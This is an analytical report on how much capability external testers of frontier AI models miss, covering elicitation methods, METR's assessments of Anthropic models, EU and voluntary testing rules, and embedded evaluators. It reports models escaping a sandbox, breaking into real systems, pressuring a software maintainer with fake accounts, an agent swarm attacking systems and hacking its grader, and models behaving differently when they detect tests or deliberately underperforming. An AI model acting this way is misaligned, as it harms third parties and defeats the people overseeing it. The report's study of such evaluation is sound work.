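METR ran several robustness checks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be more confident that it was not dramatically underestimating the model. In January 2026, it also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks and different testing software, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The results therefore don't seem to depend heavily on the testing software, although METR may still have put too little effort into eliciting the models' capabilities with both versions.

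More time does not fully remove the difficulty. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models that were already public, so no release date limited their work. They still concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Repeated answers and feedback

Much of the benefit of a larger budget comes from letting the model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed models to submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and counted a task as solved if any was correct. This raised the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, compared with counting only the first answer.

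When models could resubmit answers, the first three submissions captured 90% of the gain on FrontierMath, and the first 12 or 13 did on Humanity's Last Exam. A tester with one week therefore loses almost none of this gain, provided that the scaffold allows resubmission.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they were told that an answer was wrong and 9.3 points when they were not. This feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench.

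Testers should give the model the feedback that a real user would have. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, so AISI reasonably told models when they had succeeded at its cyber tasks. Someone who follows a model's instructions in a laboratory may wait days or weeks for a result, and may not learn which step went wrong. A biology test with instant feedback could therefore exaggerate what a user would achieve. AISI suspects that extra computation helps less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

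### Staff time and scaffolds

Developers of scaffolds seldom record how much each week of work improves performance. The best figure comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had solved up to 40% of the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF in earlier work, and that Palisade raised the score to 92% in five weeks.

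The gain is not broken down by week, but it can be estimated. The unsolved share of tasks fell from 60% to 8% over five weeks. If it shrank by the same proportion every week, about 40% would have remained unsolved after the first week. A one-week tester would then have reported a score of 60%, which is 32 percentage points below the final 92%. If the first few fixes brought most of the gain, as often happens, the gap would have been smaller. Some of the improvement may also be specific to this benchmark, because a team that works on one set of tasks for five weeks learns its quirks.

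In another of their examples, Meta reported that models succeeded at 5% of the tasks in one category of its own security benchmark and 24% in another. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, raised these figures to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call "straightforward agent modifications". Meta develops frontier models itself, so evidently even a large AI company can elicit capabilities poorly, and a developer's own result is not always a safe estimate of what external testers missed.

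Petrov and Volkov wanted to know whether many independent teams would do better than one. In March 2025 they opened a hacking competition to AI agents. It had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prize money. They had chosen the difficulty so that Palisade's own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14. Four of the other six agents solved 19, one solved 18 and one solved 14.

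React&Plan came from the same project as the 92% result on InterCode-CTF. Five weeks of work had produced an excellent score on that benchmark, but the agent tied for last place on a new set of challenges. The competition results were also surprising partly because the challenges were easier than Palisade had expected. The difference between 14 and 19 is therefore a fairer measure of what the other scaffolds added than the difference between the expected 10 and 19. Even this comparison is imperfect because the teams could use different models.

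The winners spent very different amounts of time. One team put about 500 hours into its scaffold. A single participant spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts so that the model inspected each task carefully instead of guessing. Palisade itself entered Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, with little more than a prompt about hacking challenges. All three solved 19 of the 20 challenges, which left almost no room for a better agent to score higher.

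A second competition later that month was harder, with 62 challenges over five days. The 500-hour agent did best, solving 20. Palisade entered three agents. Its prompted Claude Code, which had nearly won the first competition, solved 5, and the other two solved 3 and 2. About two thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its scaffolds for that.

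An external tester with a one-week window is in a similar position. A scaffold that worked well on last month's tasks may lack something basic that the new tasks require, in which case the score is weak evidence of what the model can do. Debugging the scaffold beforehand on an older model would probably expose the problem, and may help more than an extra week of access.

The results also give a rough estimate of how much capability evaluators miss when they rely on a single team. In the first competition, the agents solved 17.4 challenges on average, and the best solved 19. In the second, the average was 7.5 and the best was 20. An evaluator who chose one agent at random would, on average, have measured a score about 8 percentage points below the best in the first competition and 20 points below in the second. The second figure is less reliable because three of the four agents came from Palisade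 and shared a weakness.

These estimates carry over to current models less well than those for tokens. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks. METR's gains with o1-preview later that year fit this pattern. Models of that generation had little training as agents, so a scaffold had to supply steps such as checking an answer before submitting it. Newer models do more of this unprompted, and the success of a lightly prompted Claude Code in the first competition suggests that a good commercial agent can replace weeks of scaffold work on some tasks. But a missing connection to other machines would limit a current model just as severely, because even a skilled agent can't attack a server it can't reach.

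### How the losses combine

A tester with one week and black-box access usually falls short on several kinds of elicitation effort at once. Adding up the separate losses can overstate the total, because a better scaffold and a larger budget may each lead to success on the same task, which counts only once.

Models can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and the smallest limit among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. To let a model work through millions of tokens, their scaffold kept a record of the work and replaced earlier parts with a summary whenever the record became too long. Without this feature, an agent would reach its limit long before it had used 50 million tokens, and a tester could wrongly conclude that more computation doesn't help. The feature comes with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, so a tester doesn't have to use testing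 time to build it.

Refusals can also hide the gains from other elicitation methods. For example, if OpenAI hadn't first trained gpt-oss to answer the biology questions that the model refused, it might have found no gain from browsing on those questions.

None of these experiments varied fine-tuning, tokens and scaffolds together on a single closed frontier model, so it is uncertain how much capability testers miss in total. In a hacking test with a helpful-only version and a well-prepared scaffold, the token limit would probably be the main problem, and the measured time horizon could be several times too short. In a test of biology questions without a helpful-only version, refusals would matter more than the other limits. If the model deliberately holds back, the lack of fine-tuning access could matter most, but the experiments with planted abilities can't show by how much.

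Using independent teams is one of the easier remedies. The participant who worked for 17 hours did as well on the first set of challenges as the team that had worked for 500, and 17 hours fit into a single week. An organisation with five engineers could have each of them spend two days building a scaffold separately, then continue with the best one. Petrov and Volkov go further and propose public bounties for the best elicitation. Bounties work well for released models, but a developer is unlikely to give hundreds of strangers access to an unreleased one, so the public could help only after the testing window had closed.

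## The same model tested with less effort and with more

A direct measurement of what external testers miss would compare the results of two teams testing the same closed model, one with a week and a plain interface and the other with everything the developer's own staff have. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest substitute is a pair of METR assessments of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 from autumn 2026, one with far more of the company's internal data than the other.

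### Two assessments of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR (2026) had tested a snapshot of the model before release and recorded its observations on 23 September. METR could send requests to the model through an API, and Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher.

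METR concluded from this that the model was substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at tasks with verifiable results. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. METR named only one test as a main basis for the first conclusion, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

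METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out six weeks later and calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

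| | September observations | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What can this model do in AI research? | How fast is Anthropic improving its models, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI? |
| Evidence | API access, a questionnaire, an interview | Internal data on many models, about fifteen interviews |
| Main conclusion | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks | Progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 |
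| Automation of AI research | Full automation unlikely | No highly significant, fully autonomous contributions yet to the most important parts of model training, but "signs of life" |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could review and edit it | Could redact anything non-public |

The two assessments reached the same conclusion on automation, so eleven weeks of much deeper access did not uncover a dangerous ability that the shorter test had missed. This is only mildly reassuring about the shorter test, because METR hardly used those weeks to test anything. The longer assessment drew on far more information but involved barely more elicitation effort. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR relied on internal records and conversations with researchers. METR never tried the unreleased models and had not asked to, and it used most of the free tokens Anthropic supplied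 to analyse data.

More elicitation would not have answered METR's November question. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it distinguished the claim that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic from the claim that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Tests of the model can provide evidence about the first claim, but even a tester with unlimited tokens and fine-tuning access would learn little from the model about the second, because it concerns the company's recent history.

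Internal information changed what METR could conclude. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa reports that these scores made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

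The estimate is still rough. It relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One of METR's explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If weak elicitation was the reason, part of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing rather than better models.

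The two assessments are hard to compare cleanly for several other reasons. METR's team had arrived at Anthropic on 12 August, so when METR wrote its September observations, it was already six weeks into the work for the November assessment. The September conclusions officially rest only on the pre-release test, but METR must have known more about Anthropic's internal affairs than an ordinary external tester would. The snapshot was also an early one, as its label suggests, and the released model may differ from it.

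Readers can see that more information led METR to a more definite view, but the redactions hide most of what would explain the change. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it saw but could not describe. METR did not see everything either, because Anthropic could decline individual requests and, halfway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

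### What Anthropic ran and what outsiders ran

The two workloads are easier to compare for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the system card. The table lists Anthropic's tests beside those that outsiders ran.

| Subject | Anthropic's evaluations | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | CoBench, the capabilities index, other measures of acceleration | METR: a small number of tasks |
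| Biology and chemistry | Trials with people; automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences | None under a separate heading |
| Hacking | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | Additional tests of the safeguards |
| Alignment | Automated audit, review of training data, study of the model's internals, tests of covert action | One partner reported that the model had exploited a hole in its sandbox |

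METR (2026) could use the model and see its reasoning for ten business days, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR's own tests, which included the NanoGPT task, a set of conceptual arguments and an open-ended research task called Sunlight, only supplemented this information.

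Anthropic wrote in the system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR built its assessment largely on Anthropic's own scores. METR could catch mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning this way, but probably not in its measurements.

An independent check would need tasks that both organisations ran. Sunlight, the NanoGPT task and the conceptual arguments do not appear among the headings for Anthropic's own evaluations, although some of them may be among the 212 benchmarks, so there is no obvious pair of scores to compare. METR's 2025 check of GPT-4.5, in which its scores matched OpenAI's, is still the better example. It would be easy to repeat. The developer and the tester could agree on ten tasks, run them separately with their own scaffolds, and publish both sets of scores. A large gap in either direction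 would show that one side's elicitation was poor.

One reason METR increasingly relies on company information is that harder tests take time to build. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set the bound. It wrote that setting one by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. It could still say that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended task, focused on the wrong measures of success. Another month with the same 38 tasks would have added little. Asking Anthropic for its scores was quicker than building new tasks and probably more informative.

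Anthropic gave its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, so they were not necessarily short of model versions. Anthropic itself used a helpful-only variant in at least one test. The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities, but it is not helpful-only. It still refused malicious requests for code about as often as other recent Claude models. A tester with only Mythos 5.1 would therefore still face refusals, though fewer obstacles than customers of the ordinary version.

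### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger gap between two results for the same model appeared after release, when anyone could work on elicitation. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had verified the 100% score.

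A tester who used only the standard setup would have reported that Astra failed almost a third of the test, even though the right scaffold could eliminate every failure. The tester would also have ranked Astra below Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on the standard setup. Without a run of Fable in a setup adapted for Claude, it is unclear whether Astra is better at the test.

The standard setup treats all models alike, which is appropriate for ranking them. But a test for dangerous capabilities should give each model the scaffold that suits it best. External testers who examine several companies' models, with a week or two for each, have good reasons to build one scaffold and use it for all of them. The 30 points are an example of how much they can miss by doing so.

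The two ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure how much a weaker scaffold would lower results on tests for dangerous capabilities. Humans could solve all of ARC-AGI-3's environments when it launched in March 2026, so a model that solves them gives nobody an ability that people lacked. Tests in biology and hacking involve scarce expertise, which a better scaffold may not supply. The puzzles are also harmless, so refusals don't affect the scores. The gain might not carry over to another reasoning test, just as Palisade's success on one hacking benchmark did not carry over to a new set of challenges. The two runs may also have had different token budgets, in which case the scaffold didn't produce all of the gain.

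### Whether internal testing has a margin

If developers test a model with less effort than later users will apply, an external tester who does less than the developer will also fall short of those users' effort.

A developer probably has an advantage over outside users in methods, at least while its weights stay secure, because customers can use few of the methods open to its staff. An advantage in staff time is more doubtful. In one of Anthropic's biology evaluations of Mythos 5.2, participants used the model to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions,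 up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Suppose an attacker works with the model full-time for three months, or about 500 hours. If each participant had 16 hours, M in working time is 16 / 500, or about 0.03. Adding up the hours of all 16 people in one scenario gives 256 hours and an M of about 0.5, but this overstates the test's depth because nobody got beyond the second working day. Expert participants may achieve more in an hour than most attackers would, which narrows the gap. The trial also seems better suited to measuring how much time the model saves than to finding the most anyone could do with it. Still, it is weak evidence about what a determined user could do over several months.

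The teams also ran into significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributed to its products and tools rather than to the model's abilities. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, testers would fix such problems and rerun the task. The low feasibility scores may partly reflect faulty software. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and isn't convinced that this kind of trial would reveal the danger in advance.

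Full access to a model does not make up for an inadequate test. Anthropic tested how well the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and measured effects on simulated people rather than real ones. An external tester using the same test would have been no worse off than Anthropic.

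### Haste and blind spots inside the company

Developers' staff also work under time pressure. The Financial Times's sources on OpenAI's shortened tests included employees. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a quick search that missed something serious. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cyber evaluations in which Claude had broken into real systems. An outside partner had built the evaluations and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly and had about 141,000 transcripts to check, so it used an AI agent to search them. The search found three incidents.

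The July search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

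This is a rare record of one company doing the same job with less effort and then with far more. The quick search found three of the four known incidents. The company discovered the fourth while preparing material for an outsider, and the much larger search found no others. However, that search looked only for signs of internet access, so its result doesn't cover other kinds of misbehaviour. Searching transcripts is also easier than elicitation, because the evidence already exists.

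Bot Mutiny notes that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and reported vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

Even access to a model's internal activity can reveal that a test is unreliable without showing how to correct it. In the automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read this activity to find out whether the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An external tester with black-box access could count only the cases in which the model mentioned the test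 in its text. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic uses its internal evidence to argue that catastrophic risk is low. METR has reviewed parts of these reports and repeatedly found that the conclusion is probably right but the evidence for it is not good enough.

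METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's employees. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

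Staff opinions about a model's abilities can also mislead in the other direction. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because employees who set up experiments faster still have to wait for computing power to run them.

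METR had the private version and much other internal data for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the more worrying kind of disagreement because a warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when its models reach it.

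METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developer did not intend, involved less work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. However, they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and after reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

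Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their conclusion therefore depends on capability tests, which in turn depend on elicitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as the first limitation of its argument that models might have stronger covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed) than the company believes. If internal tests have underestimated these capabilities, keeping the risk low would depend more on safeguards that METR already considers weak. Each new model is also likely to be more capable, so limited capabilities will become a weaker reason to think the risk is low.

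## Rules and agreements that set testers' time and access

Developers decide most of the terms on which outsiders test their models. Since 2025, however, a European code, a voluntary standard and an American executive order have set out how much time or access testers should get. In autumn 2026, several company leaders called for testers to work inside the companies.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding minimum. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and most of the risks it covers, which include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The word "most" leaves developers room to argue that a particular test needs less time.

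The code is vaguer about access, requiring only that it be "appropriate". It is more specific about monitoring after release, for which outside testers must get the model version with the fewest safeguards and its reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same should apply before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. Their reading is sensible, but a developer's lawyers could read the text differently. Testers must also get the system prompt, the training data and earlier test results where the risk and the method call for it.

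On paper, the code's requirement to match the elicitation of likely misuse actors matters more than the 20 days, because a test that falls short of it is inadequate however long it took. In practice, the 20 days may be the only part anyone checks, because a regulator can easily count days but there is no agreed way to measure elicitation effort.

The two main exceptions allow a developer to skip external testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified testers and found none. The second exception could matter in fields such as biology, where few organisations have both the expertise and the security to test a frontier model.

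Signing the code is voluntary, but the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has not signed can try to show in another way that it complies.

Twenty business days alone would not restore a margin. With the rate-limited connection in the earlier example, testers could make at most about 40 attempts per task in that time, and even if all 40 failed, the true success rate could still be 7%. The code also requires adequate resources but does not specify how many tokens that includes. The 20 days would help most with revising the scaffold, because testers would have time for many more rounds of changes.

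### AEF-1 and the American order

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for external tests, including enough technical access to assess the subject of the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers should also get system prompts, information about training, the developer's own results and known vulnerabilities, as far as a trustworthy test requires them. Like the European code, AEF-1 does not specify when a test needs each kind of access.

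However, AEF-1 sensibly recommends that testers be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can. This ties testers' methods to those of later users, as a margin requires. The rule would have applied to GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune. It gives no margin over a thief who steals the weights, and a developer can avoid it by not selling fine-tuning.

The standard has no legal force. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, cites early adoption in work by three testers, Transluce (a non-profit research group that studies AI behaviour), METR and SecureBio. A tester can insist on such terms only if it is willing to turn down a developer who refuses them, and most testers need the access more than the developer needs the test.

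Governments have more leverage than private testers. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. That is 21 or 22 working days, slightly more than the European standard. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still follow the framework. The order also does nothing for private testers.

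The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes something close to one, because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A government that can do this can probably get the access it asks for. Outsiders cannot judge whether its testers then have an overload margin, since the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information.

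### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the European code's word "appropriate" more concrete by matching an access level to each of the three standards the code mentions for developers: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes. They based the matches on published evaluation reports, the research literature and discussions with experts.

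| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Outputs, reasoning traces, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters switched on or off | Also unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | Also activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
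| Information about internal tests | Statements about results and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the result |

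In their survey, Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given external testers more than 20 business days. Several had given much less. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had about a week, so those tests did not reach even the lowest level for testing time. The survey covers only what companies and testers have published, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that actual access may differ.

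It is not entirely clear whether the paper treats 20 days as enough time for testers to design their own evaluations and rerun failed ones. It describes Level 1 testers as having too little time for either, yet it lists at least 20 business days for that level and elsewhere describes 20 days as long enough for both. These statements may both be true, because 20 days is enough to revise a scaffold many times but hardly enough to invent a new kind of test, as Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

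The evidence that Level 2 is the current state of the art is also weak in places. The fine-tuning example seems to be a service that OpenAI offered to the public, rather than an arrangement with testers before a release. The claim that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" may still be right, because a company that already runs a fine-tuning service for customers has built most of what it needs.

Matching the level of access to the size of the capability jump requires someone to know the size of the jump before the test, usually the developer, going by its own results. If the developer has under-elicited the model, it will classify a large jump as a minor update and give external testers the access least likely to reveal the mistake. Basing the level on something that doesn't depend on elicitation, such as the amount of computation used in training, would be safer.

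Charnock and colleagues also note that a developer who cannot offer more time could offer log-probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer samples. But they warn that one kind of access can't really substitute for another, because a tester with only a few days can't make much use of extra documents, and deeper access usually takes more time to exploit. A developer that gives testers activations and gradients for a week has met part of Level 3 without adding much to the test.

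### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Companies have real reasons for these limits. One is to prevent the theft of model details. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture by analysing log-probabilities, and someone with activations and gradients could recover more, possibly including some of the weights. Testers who study the safety filters learn how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Testers who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

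Models with few safeguards are dangerous. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Such models can also cause harm that nobody intends. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries deal with similar risks every day. Testers can work through an interface or on the developer's premises. The developer can limit their accounts to what they need, set the accounts to expire automatically, and log everything the testers do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to remote evaluations and safeguards for both sides' data. But some of the more advanced tools are not ready. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even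 its owner cannot look into, still require all parties to be online at the same time, and other methods are too slow for large models.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the questions end up in the training data, the next model will score well on them whether or not it is more capable, and the tester will have to write new ones. This is harder to prevent when a test runs entirely on the developer's computers.

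The security argument is a good reason to be careful with access to gradients, or to a version of the model that will help with any request, but it does not explain why testers get five days instead of 28, or why four of them share one connection. A tester who has seen a model's outputs for a week learns few additional trade secrets in the next three weeks.

The risk of theft is also a reason for more thorough tests. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* appeared alongside news of a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers. If they are, developers should worry about giving outsiders more access. But they should also expect that someone may steal the weights and fine-tune the model without restriction. Testers who can't do the same would have no advantage over the thief in drawing out the model's capabilities.

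Staff time is a more mundane obstacle. Somebody at the company has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and people who can do this are usually busy just before a release. Standard terms and a single contact person would save some negotiation and confusion. Charnock and colleagues also argue that because companies already commission voluntary assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. This does not follow, because commissioning assessments suggests only that companies find the present level of access worthwhile, and they could still find deeper access too burdensome.

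The release date is probably the hardest limit to change. A developer that waits four weeks for a test loses four weeks of sales and may lose its lead. Testing an early checkpoint avoids the delay, but the released model may then differ from the one tested, as happened with o1-preview. Unlike safeguards borrowed from banks or drug companies, a rule that applied to every developer would partly solve this problem, because nobody would fall behind by complying.

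### Harm before the final checkpoint

All of these rules assume that release is the dangerous moment. An incident in July 2026 cast doubt on this. A swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the targets were unrelated to the agents' task, that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

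Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A tester who gets a model shortly before release cannot prevent something that happened months earlier, even with unlimited tokens and full access to the weights.

Apollo Research gives three reasons for working inside the company. First, some of the worst risks arise when the developer uses a model internally, for instance if the model sabotages the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In an earlier post, Apollo concluded from this third point that external testers need white-box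 access, since a deceptive model that detects a test could behave well until its release.

OpenAI's own staff had employee access in July, and the incident still happened. An embedded evaluator would have prevented it only by looking at the right training run at the right time and persuading someone to stop the run. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, because it had already been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. The incident is strong evidence against relying on final tests alone, but much weaker evidence that a few outsiders would have noticed what the insiders missed.

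### The September pledges

In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' position, because they work under a contract and lack a bank supervisor's legal authority.

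Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They welcomed public statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and set out five minimum conditions:

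- evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control;
- each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, which may report their disagreements;
- evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions;
- the company cannot retaliate against unwelcome findings, including by cutting off funding;
- evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

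The last condition is stricter than Amodei's wording. The signatories asked for the systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, which would include whatever the company uses for elicitation. An ordinary employee of an AI company may have no access to the weights or the details of a training run.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that would embed evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce. They know first-hand which restrictions have hampered them, but they would also benefit from more work and better terms. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research enthusiastically welcomed the pledges but warned that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

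### OpenAI's November pilots

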